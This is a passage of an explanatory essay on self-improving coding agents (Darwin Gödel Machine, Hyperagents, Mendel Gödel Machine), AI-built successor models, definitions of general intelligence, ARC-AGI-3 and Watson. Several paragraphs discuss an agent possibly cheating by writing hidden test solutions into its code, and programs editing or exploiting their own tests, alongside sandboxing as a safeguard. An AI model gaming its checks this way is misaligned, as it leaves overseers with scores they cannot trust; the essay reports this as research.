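| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without the archive, the system hardly improved, because one bad edit made all the later ones harder. The third row is the most useful for judging self-improvement. In that version, agents could not use their improved code to make further edits, yet the SWE-bench score still rose 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is the evidence that better agents also made better edits.

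Extra spending may account for some of those 11 points. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions in the second and third rows cost about $10,000 each. The result for the full system seems repeatable, since three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On the whole Polyglot benchmark, most of which was not used in the editing, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

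The best agent performed about as well as OpenHands, an open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51 percent of the same SWE-bench tasks. Some closed commercial agents did better than both.

Some of the improvements also helped other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the starting agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5 percent. On Polyglot, after the same kind of swap, the best agent scored only 1.2 points higher than the starting agent. The edits that helped on Polyglot seem to have suited the model used during testing.

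SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. In September 2026, the research organization Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. These flaws make the 50 percent score hard to interpret. They matter less for comparing versions, which all used the same model and tasks, and the results on Polyglot show the same trend.

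The model that suggested changes had access to the hidden tests for the failed task, so it could have cheated by proposing to write the solutions into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues read the edits and logs and found no sign of this.

### Hyperagents

Researchers wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions for proposing changes, and no agent could alter them. The system could still get better at improving itself, because it was tested on programming tasks and editing its own code is also programming. Getting better at most other skills, such as writing poetry, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

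Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made the improvement procedure editable too. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. The archive works much as before.

In programming, the extra freedom made little difference. The score on the 50-task Polyglot set rose from 14 to 34 percent, compared with 38 percent for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The researchers then had the agent predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper and, separately, write a reward function, a formula that a simulated four-legged robot uses to learn a movement. The table gives the median scores of five runs on new tasks, where higher is better.

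| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The starting agent's 0.0 on paper decisions exaggerates the progress, because the agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format. Random guesses between "accept" and "reject" would be right about half the time if the two were equally common. Hyperagents did about as well as the version that people had adapted with instructions for each task, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Hyperagents did not need anyone to write those instructions.

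The meta agents also built tools for their own later use. One kept a record of which versions had scored well and wrote notes on why others had failed. In one case, the task agent accepted 99 percent of papers and got only 49 percent of the decisions right. Code the hyperagent had added detected the imbalance, and accuracy rose to 63 percent after a correction.

To find out whether such tools help with unfamiliar work, the researchers moved hyperagents from these two tasks to grading solutions to math olympiad problems. They kept each meta agent unchanged and let it make 50 edits to a task agent. The original meta agent produced a median improvement of 0.0, while those developed on the earlier tasks produced 0.630. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.620, so nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes the edits. This is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs,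 although part of the gain again came from formatting answers correctly.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. Experience seems to have helped early on without raising the final scores much. In all these settings, improvement leveled off within a few hundred rounds.

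In a separate trial, the researchers let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score on the first two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the hyperagents' rules, and 0.532 with the human-designed rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial gives no reason to think that hyperagents could already replace the human-designed rule.

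### The Mendel Gödel Machine

Earlier systems typically based each edit on one failed attempt at one task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents more evidence. Their system sometimes shows an agent its attempts at two different tasks, so it can look for a weakness that affects both. At other times it shows the agent how an agent from a different branch of the family tree handled the same task. The first agent then adapts that agent's approach to its own code, without copying code directly.

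Comparing two failures could help an agent find a fault in its code. Suppose an agent fails a task that depends on four parts of its code, one of which is faulty. If it chooses a part at random, and has an 80 percent chance of repairing the fault when it chooses correctly, its chance of success is 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2. Suppose the same fault also makes the agent fail a second task, which depends on only two of those four parts. The agent can limit its search to those two, which doubles its chance of success to 1/2 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the two failures have different causes, though, the comparison may lead it to the wrong part.

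Liu and colleagues compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that chooses parents partly by how well their descendants perform. Both used the same open language model, the same starting agent, 200 test attempts and 24 edits.

| Benchmark (60 tasks) | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
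| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

The five-point lead on SWE-bench amounts to three tasks, which is too few to mean much. The lead on Polyglot is about nine tasks. Results on these small sets also seem to vary a lot by chance. When the researchers removed the comparison between branches but kept the one between tasks, the system scored 74.6 percent on Polyglot, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither comparison. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how often they could repeat them.

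Tests on other benchmarks are stronger evidence that the edits were useful. The researchers tested the agent that had developed on Polyglot, without further edits, on two other sets of software problems. It scored 26.7 percent on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 16.7 percent for the starting agent, and 55.0 percent on SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 41.7 percent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent hardly improved on one and got worse on the other.

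### What these systems cannot change

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points out that the field has moved from proofs to tests, and then to improvement procedures that a program can edit. Each working system still has a fixed part, as Eurisko did.

| System | What it can rewrite | Model weights | Tests | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, including how it proposes changes |
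| Hyperagents | The same, and how it proposes changes | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, except for the choice of parents in one trial |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's scaffold | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed, including which evidence an edit uses |

The outer loop is the code that chooses parents, starts the tests and manages the archive. Python can express any computation, so in principle an agent could write a script to train a new language model. Zhang and colleagues left model training out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because it takes so much computation.

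Keeping the tests fixed is partly a safety measure. A program that could edit its own tests could get a perfect score by making them easier, much as Eurisko's heuristic raised its own worth by claiming credit. A program can still learn to exploit weaknesses in fixed tests. In both the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents experiments, researchers ran the agents' code in isolated environments and kept records of the changes so that people could review them.

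### Models that help build their successors

AI companies use language models to help people build the next model. This can change everything the systems above leave fixed, including the weights, because the company trains a new model from scratch or continues training an old one.

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its shared code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

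In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI notes that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

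All of these figures come from companies assessing their own products. Even if they are accurate, they do not show that Claude or an OpenAI model rewrites itself. The model that writes the code stays the same, and its code helps build a different model. People decide whether to start the training and whether to release the result. As with Watson and IBM's engineers, the system rewrites itself only if the company is counted as part of it, although the software now does much more of the engineers' work.

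AI can also write a large share of a project's code without making the project much faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 for writing code and 60 for choosing questions, waiting for experiments and judging results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days, which is about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be less than 1.7 times as fast.

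### Is AI development accelerating?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The term refers to a process in which systems help build better systems, which then help even more. If this were already having a strong effect, progress should be accelerating.

There is some evidence of faster progress. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are about four months. METR considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

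Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. That change came before Claude was writing much of Anthropic's code, so AI-written code probably did not cause it. Epoch's September 2026 update puts the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, so progress on the index has not sped up again as AI-written code has grown. AI-written code could still have helped maintain the pace if improvements are getting harder to find.

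Researchers have also found that writing more code does not lead to equally large gains in results. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on software development. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

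In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected the results in both case studies. Although there were only two cases, they suggest that these agents still find it harder to judge what counts as a good result than to write the code. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

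## How narrow and general systems are told apart

Self-modification and breadth are separate properties, so deciding whether a system is narrow or general requires its own test. Watson is narrow under each of four definitions published between 2007 and 2025, though for different reasons. The definitions give more varied results for current language models.

### Many subjects, one kind of task

Watson could answer clues about opera, cell division and airports, but it did much the same thing with each one, taking in a short text and returning a name or phrase. It could handle a very large number of subjects (*breadth of topic*) but could do only a small number of different things with them (*breadth of task*).

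| | One kind of task | Many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | BASEBALL | A hospital assistant that answers questions, summarizes records and drafts letters |
| Many subjects | Watson | A general-purpose language model |

Watson also placed bets and chose clues, but IBM had written separate programs for those jobs.

The journalist Stephen Baker, who spent a year with IBM's team, described some of Watson's limits in Scientific American's *Watson, the Computer Jeopardy! Champion, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Watson was good at "Before and After" clues, which join two names that share a word. For example, a moonwalking singer who is also a southern city is "Michael Jackson Mississippi". Baker doubted that this skill would be much use outside the studio. He also noted that Watson could easily find that water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius but could draw no conclusions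 from it. A project called HALO, which taught a computer high-school chemistry, covered fewer topics than Watson but could reason from such facts, though only within the small body of knowledge that people had given it.

Watson was arguably more than a narrow system. IBM was adapting it to medicine and hoped to use it in law and on technical help desks. Combined with self-driving software, it might have driven a taxi while advising the passenger about a faulty phone. If "general" means good at a large number of tasks, adding enough abilities like these would eventually produce a general system. A definition that instead requires easy mastery of new fields might exclude many humans, since most people are bad at unfamiliar work.

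The opposing argument is that a narrow system depends on a person to add each new ability. Watson could not play Parcheesi, a simple board game, until a person wrote new code for it, while a child can learn the game from the rules on the box. A thousand such systems joined together would still need a programmer for the next unfamiliar task. This argument is stronger because people can learn unfamiliar tasks without a programmer and Watson could not, however many jobs it could do. Narrowness is still a matter of degree. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could only play chess, while Watson could process ordinary English on almost any subject, and a general system might have used something like it as a component.

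### Performance in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to turn the idea of generality into mathematics. They reviewed definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for it is:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

The symbols have the following meanings:

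- *π* is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, such as a game or puzzle, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
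- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(*π*), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The sum needs weights because it has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

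The following example uses three invented environments that are far simpler than real ones. A specialist program performs perfectly in the most complex environment but is useless in the two easy ones, where a simple learner does moderately well.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0 | 0.4 |
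| C | 12 bits | 0.0002 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.0002 | 0.075 |

Legg and Hutter conclude that an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would have more universal intelligence than Deep Blue, because it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. They add that if the rules of chess changed, the world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people adapted it.

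Watson resembles a specialist because it earned high rewards in one complex environment. It could not have taken part in one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, which rewards an agent for switching between "up" and "down".

Nobody can calculate Watson's exact score, however, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Different weights can change the ranking. If environment C had a weight of 0.5 in the example, the specialist would easily get the highest score.

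### How efficiently a system learns

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how different the new tasks were. Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

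Suppose two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and both learn to answer 70 percent of quiz questions correctly. If one needed 25,000 practice questions and the other needed 50, they are equally skilled, but the second is much more intelligent by this definition. Watson was more like the first program, and people had also built a great deal into it by hand.

This also explains why the same victory means different things for a person and a machine. Nobody is born knowing how to play *Jeopardy!*, so Ken Jennings must have become so good at it through a general ability to learn. Watson's skill came mostly from its developers, and Chollet attributes the intelligence involved in making such a program to the people who made it.

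He describes three degrees of *generalization*, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones:

- *Local generalization* means handling new examples of a familiar task.
- *Broad generalization* means handling a wide category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators did not foresee. Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is an example.
- *Extreme generalization* means handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones.

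Watson achieved local generalization, since it answered clues it had never seen. It also inferred hidden letter patterns during a match, but IBM's programmers had anticipated those patterns. Chollet separates what is new to a system from what is new to its developers, so by his distinction this does not show broader generalization. People also had to adapt Watson to TREC questions and medicine.

Others accept that quick learning is a sign of intelligence but don't accept that it is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that such a broad everyday idea can be reduced to one kind of efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the practical concern that a test made from one class of abstract puzzles may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

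### Performance and breadth as separate scales

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate systems on performance and generality. On the performance scale, "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. Below these is "Emerging", for systems that do as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Generality has only two values, narrow and general. To count as general at a given performance level, a system must reach that level on most non-physical tasks and be able to learn new ones.

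Morris and colleagues list Watson as Competent Narrow AI, alongside the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. "Narrow" fits, but "Competent" seems low for a program that beat two Jeopardy! champions. IBM cites that victory among its examples of narrow systems that arguably outperform all humans at their own task. Morris and colleagues describe their placements as approximate, and they may have had Watson's later commercial versions in mind.

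Dividing systems into only narrow and general is also crude. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares their scheme with that of Morris and colleagues, and reports that they criticized Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing and based their own five levels on the range of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between narrow and general, for systems that perform a diverse set of tasks in several domains. Watson covered many domains but would not qualify as broad, because it did not perform a diverse set of tasks in any of them.

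### Comparison with an educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It divides thinking into ten abilities, using a theory that psychologists developed from more than a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 percent, and a system that scores 100 percent is an AGI.

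| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

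Hendrycks and colleagues did not score Watson, but their profile allows a rough estimate. Full marks for general knowledge would give Watson only 10 percent, and it would probably lose some of those marks on commonsense questions, such as what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. It would get nothing for seeing, hearing or writing a paragraph. Because it could decline to answer when its confidence was low, it might earn a point or two for not inventing answers, where both GPT models scored 0 out of 4.

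The zeros for memory storage are the most important result for present models. In one sample question, the user asks what they and a colleague discussed yesterday. GPT-5 could use that information if someone put it in the prompt, but Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround a "capability contortion". They apply the same term to retrieval-augmented generation, because fetching facts from a database is not the same as learning from experience.

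The equal weights are debatable. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, even if it earns 9 of the 10 points for speed. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of a system that scores 90 percent in total but has no long-term memory, and recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

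### Where the definitions disagree

Two imaginary systems show the disagreement more clearly than Watson does. Developers have trained the first to be an expert at nearly every task educated people do, but it cannot learn anything else. The second learns very quickly but starts with almost no knowledge.

| Definition | Expert that cannot learn | Fast learner that knows little |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Lower, because most environments are unfamiliar | Higher |
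| Efficiency in acquiring skills | Very low | Very high |
| Levels of performance and generality | High performance, but not general | Low performance until it has learned more |
| Ten abilities | Up to about 90% | Low until it has learned more |

A fast learner may become an expert, but the definitions differ on whether to give it credit before it does. People may disagree in the same way about whether a bright child is more intelligent than a well-informed adult.

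Morris and colleagues also differ from Hendrycks and colleagues on whether workarounds should count. Morris and colleagues judge what a system can do, not how it does it, so a model that answers reliably with the help of a search index should get full credit. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the index can hide a missing ability. Which approach is better depends on the purpose. A company that wants correct answers has little reason to care where they come from, but the source matters to someone predicting how the system will cope with months of new experience.

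### ARC-AGI-3

Recent evidence about generality comes from a test based on Chollet's definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this test, a collection of small interactive games. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the player gets no instructions and has to explore each game to find out its rules and goal.

The score depends on *action efficiency*, the number of moves a player needs to solve a game the first time they play it. If a typical person solves a game in 40 moves and a program needs 400, the program has solved it but learned much less efficiently. An AI system beats the benchmark if its average efficiency across all the private games, which it has never seen, is at least as good as people's.

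| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% |

The 0.50 percent score was the best result when the benchmark was released, according to an April revision of the paper. The GPT-5.5 score is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Claude Opus 5 score is from ARC Prize's July report on that model.

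A harness is the software that connects a model to the games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness had made its models look worse than they were. The Decoder explains that this harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, while OpenAI's own setup kept it and summarized older material. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without special settings for each company keeps comparisons fair.

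ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two setups. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and the Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which TNW itself had published. Those scores came from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 percent and Sol's 7.8 percent. The 99.9 percent still indicates what Astra can do with suitable software around it.

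ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can take on a new task without new code from a programmer, the ability Watson most clearly lacked. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. In a statement published by OpenAI, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

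ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", TNW reports, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". One reason for caution is that the games vary but are all one form of task, so a high score could mislead, just as Watson's range of subjects could. Developers also know what kind of game to expect and can train their models on similar ones, even if they never see the private games. Unlike Watson, though, Astra is also used for many other kinds of work.

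Success at such games would add little to a system's score under the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. They count abstract puzzles of this kind as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had 7 of the 10 points, so full marks in that category would raise its total only from 57 to 60 percent. Its score for long-term memory would still be zero unless that had improved as well.

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they could discuss many topics, perform many tasks, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough without reliable performance. They rated those models as only Emerging AGI and named mathematics and factual accuracy as weak points. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics but none for avoiding invented facts,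 so the objection was weaker but still applied to factual accuracy.

It is hard to tell whether the newest models have reached Competent AGI, because that requires comparing them with skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the levels, concludes that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human thinking or include robust comparisons with people.

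### Does a general system have to modify itself?

None of the four definitions makes rewriting one's own code a condition of generality, and none requires a system to choose its own goals.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence places no limits on an agent's internal workings. If one program rewrites its code and another only adds to its memory, they get the same score if they choose the same actions. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, follows one fixed rule: it considers every environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows that even perfect intelligence, by this definition, does not require self-modification.

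Chollet and Morris et al. both require the ability to learn new tasks, so something in the system has to change, though not necessarily its instructions or even its weights. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3 games by keeping notes and earlier reasoning, which are working state if the system discards them after the game. A system can therefore learn this way without modifying itself in the strict sense.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues comes closest to requiring self-modification, because a system without lasting memory cannot score 100 percent. A system could pass most of the memory tests by changing its weights or storing data, but one test involves learning a procedure, such as a new format for balance sheets, and carrying it out when asked days later. A system that saves the steps and follows them has arguably added an instruction to its own program, like the assistant that saves a note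 about using kilometers. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without people and produce much better systems. They expect that some such strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

Other schemes do include self-improvement, but at different levels. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) has three levels and reserves the highest, "Ultimate AGI", for systems that can develop further without human effort. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) puts "Self-Improving AI" two levels below full AGI. To reach that level, a system has to keep improving for at least seven days in a row, with a record of its changes that others can check, but improvement in one domain is enough.

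## Whether answering software can direct itself

Self-direction covers at least four abilities, and Watson had only some of them. It was a narrow system and did not rewrite its own code, but it chose clues and decided how much to bet during a match without human input. A viewer could reasonably have concluded from this that it was directing itself.

### Four parts of self-direction

- *Starting unasked* means acting when nobody has requested anything. To check for it, leave the system running with no input and see whether it does anything.
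- *Keeping a goal across tasks* means that the work on one task serves an aim that carries over to the next. To check for it, see whether the system's choices depend on how earlier tasks went.
- *Choosing subtasks* means working out the steps towards an end. To check for it, change the circumstances and see whether the steps change too.
- *Revising the goal* means replacing the aim itself. To check for it, look for a change in what the system counts as success, and find out who made it.

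A goal here is only the result that a program's calculations favor. Using the word this way leaves open whether the program wants anything.

Starting without being asked is the easiest part of self-direction to build. A short script can check a server every minute and email the owner when the server stops. The capitals program would also start unasked if someone set it to print a capital every morning. Because a schedule like this is a standing request from a person, starting unasked is weak evidence of self-direction on its own.

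A change in a system's strategy can be mistaken for a change in its goal. When Watson's threshold for buzzing fell to zero near the end of a practice game, the best way to win had changed, but the goal was still to win. Discovering a goal is also different from revising one. GPT-6 Astra had to work out what counted as winning in each ARC-AGI-3 game, but the games' designers had already decided that.

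### Watson's choices

| Part | Did Watson have it? | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Starting unasked | No. It acted when a clue appeared or its turn came to choose or bet | When each program should run |
| Keeping a goal across tasks | Yes, until the match ended | That the goal was to win |
| Choosing subtasks | Yes. It chose clues, bets and search queries | Which kinds of choice it could make |
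| Revising the goal | No | When winning should give way to caution |

Watson based its bets on the scores and how much of the match remained, so it kept a goal from one clue to the next. The researchers chose that goal and qualified it by limiting how much Watson could risk. Watson could not have set those limits itself or chosen a different goal, such as keeping the game close to entertain viewers.

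IBM's later products depended on people in similar ways. In October 2016, David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson business, told Fortune that some parts of Watson did "unsupervised learning", which means finding patterns without labeled answers, and he called this a step toward artificial general intelligence (Leaf (2016), in *IBM Watson*). But he would not have trusted Watson to learn to read medical papers that way. Instead, people marked its readings right or wrong, and it adjusted its weights until it would have produced the right ones. By then IBM had separate versions of Watson for oncology, radiology, law, tax and customer service, because each worked better with a single subject.

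A program can learn without labels and still not choose what it learns. For example, it can sort news articles into topics that nobody has named, but it sorts only the articles that someone gives it. Kenny added that this kind of learning requires leaving Watson running at all times, "just like the human brain". Running continuously does not make a program self-directed, since a web server also runs continuously but does nothing until it receives a request.

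### Eight combinations

A program can have or lack each of breadth, self-modification and self-direction, which gives eight combinations. The table uses the strict definition of self-modification. No program in it revises its own final goal, so "yes" under self-direction means only that the program has the other three parts.

| Broad? | Self-modifying? | Self-directed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
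| No | No | No | BASEBALL |
| No | No | Yes | A robot vacuum cleaner that runs on a schedule |
| No | Yes | No | The Darwin Gödel Machine |
| No | Yes | Yes | Eurisko, in part |
| Yes | No | No | A frozen general-purpose language model that answers one prompt at a time |
| Yes | No | Yes | The same model in a scaffold that starts it on a timer and lets it choose its steps |
| Yes | Yes | No | An assistant that saves standing instructions for itself, in a weak sense |
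| Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear example |

Some of these placements are debatable. Eurisko explored a subject without needing a request for each step, but Lenat chose the subjects and threw out its bad ideas. The Darwin Gödel Machine contains a general language model, but it counts as narrow here because its researchers developed and tested it only on programming. Watson belongs with BASEBALL, although it kept a goal and chose subtasks during a match.

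The two rows with a frozen general model differ only in the scaffold. A developer who adds a timer and a loop gets a program that starts without a request and works through many steps, but this adds nothing to the model's knowledge, and the code stays as the developer left it. If the developer instead lets the model edit its own prompt file, it can modify itself but does nothing until someone types a request. The Darwin Gödel Machine became much better at programming, but no version of it gained the ability to choose its own tasks.

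Adding one property therefore does not supply the others, but it can make them much easier to add. The Darwin Gödel Machine works because its language model can already write Python, whereas a developer who wanted a self-modifying vacuum cleaner would have to start almost from nothing. Breadth in particular gives developers the means to build the other two properties, and a large part of the dispute over tools and agents is about whether they will.

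### Searle's argument that Watson understood nothing

The philosopher John Searle denied that Watson could think at all. His 2011 article in the Wall Street Journal had the headline "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", as Warthen, in *Just FYI*, reports. The argument in it, known as the Chinese room, dates from a paper he published in 1980:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an instruction book in English. The boxes are the database and the book is the program.
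2. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the book and passes out symbols that, to them, are a fluent speaker's answers.
3. He still understands no Chinese.
4. A computer running a program does nothing more than he does, so running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

If this is right, Watson understood neither the clues nor its answers, and did not know that it was playing a game.

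Boris Katz of MIT reached a similar verdict based on Watson's mistakes. MIT Technology Review's *The Brains Behind Watson* (2011) reports that he called Watson a great achievement but argued that blunders such as "Toronto" show that it is not capable of anything like human cognition. Mistakes alone are weak evidence of this, because Ken Jennings also gave a wrong answer about Oreo cookies and nobody doubts that he can think. The kind of mistake is stronger evidence, since few adults who know Toronto would call it American. Searle's argument would apply even to a Watson that never got a clue wrong.

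The best-known objection is that the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the understanding could belong to the whole system of man, book and boxes. Searle replied that even if he memorized the book and the symbols, so that the whole system was inside him, he still would not understand Chinese. Defenders of the objection answer that the memorized program would be a second system running in his head, and that he need not share its abilities.

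The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought the Chinese room story misleads people by making the program seem simple. A program that could hold such a conversation would need memory and a great deal of knowledge about the world, which is hard to imagine as a man leafing through a book. An early version of Watson took two hours per question on one processor. If that processor carried out a billion steps a second, a person doing one step a second would need about 230,000 years to answer one question. This is a reason to distrust a quick intuition that the room can't understand anything, though it doesn't prove that the room does.

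Others concede that Watson lacked understanding but reject Searle's general conclusion. They argue that a program could understand words if cameras, microphones and limbs connected it to the things the words refer to. Watson had no such connection, so it could answer "light" without ever having detected light.

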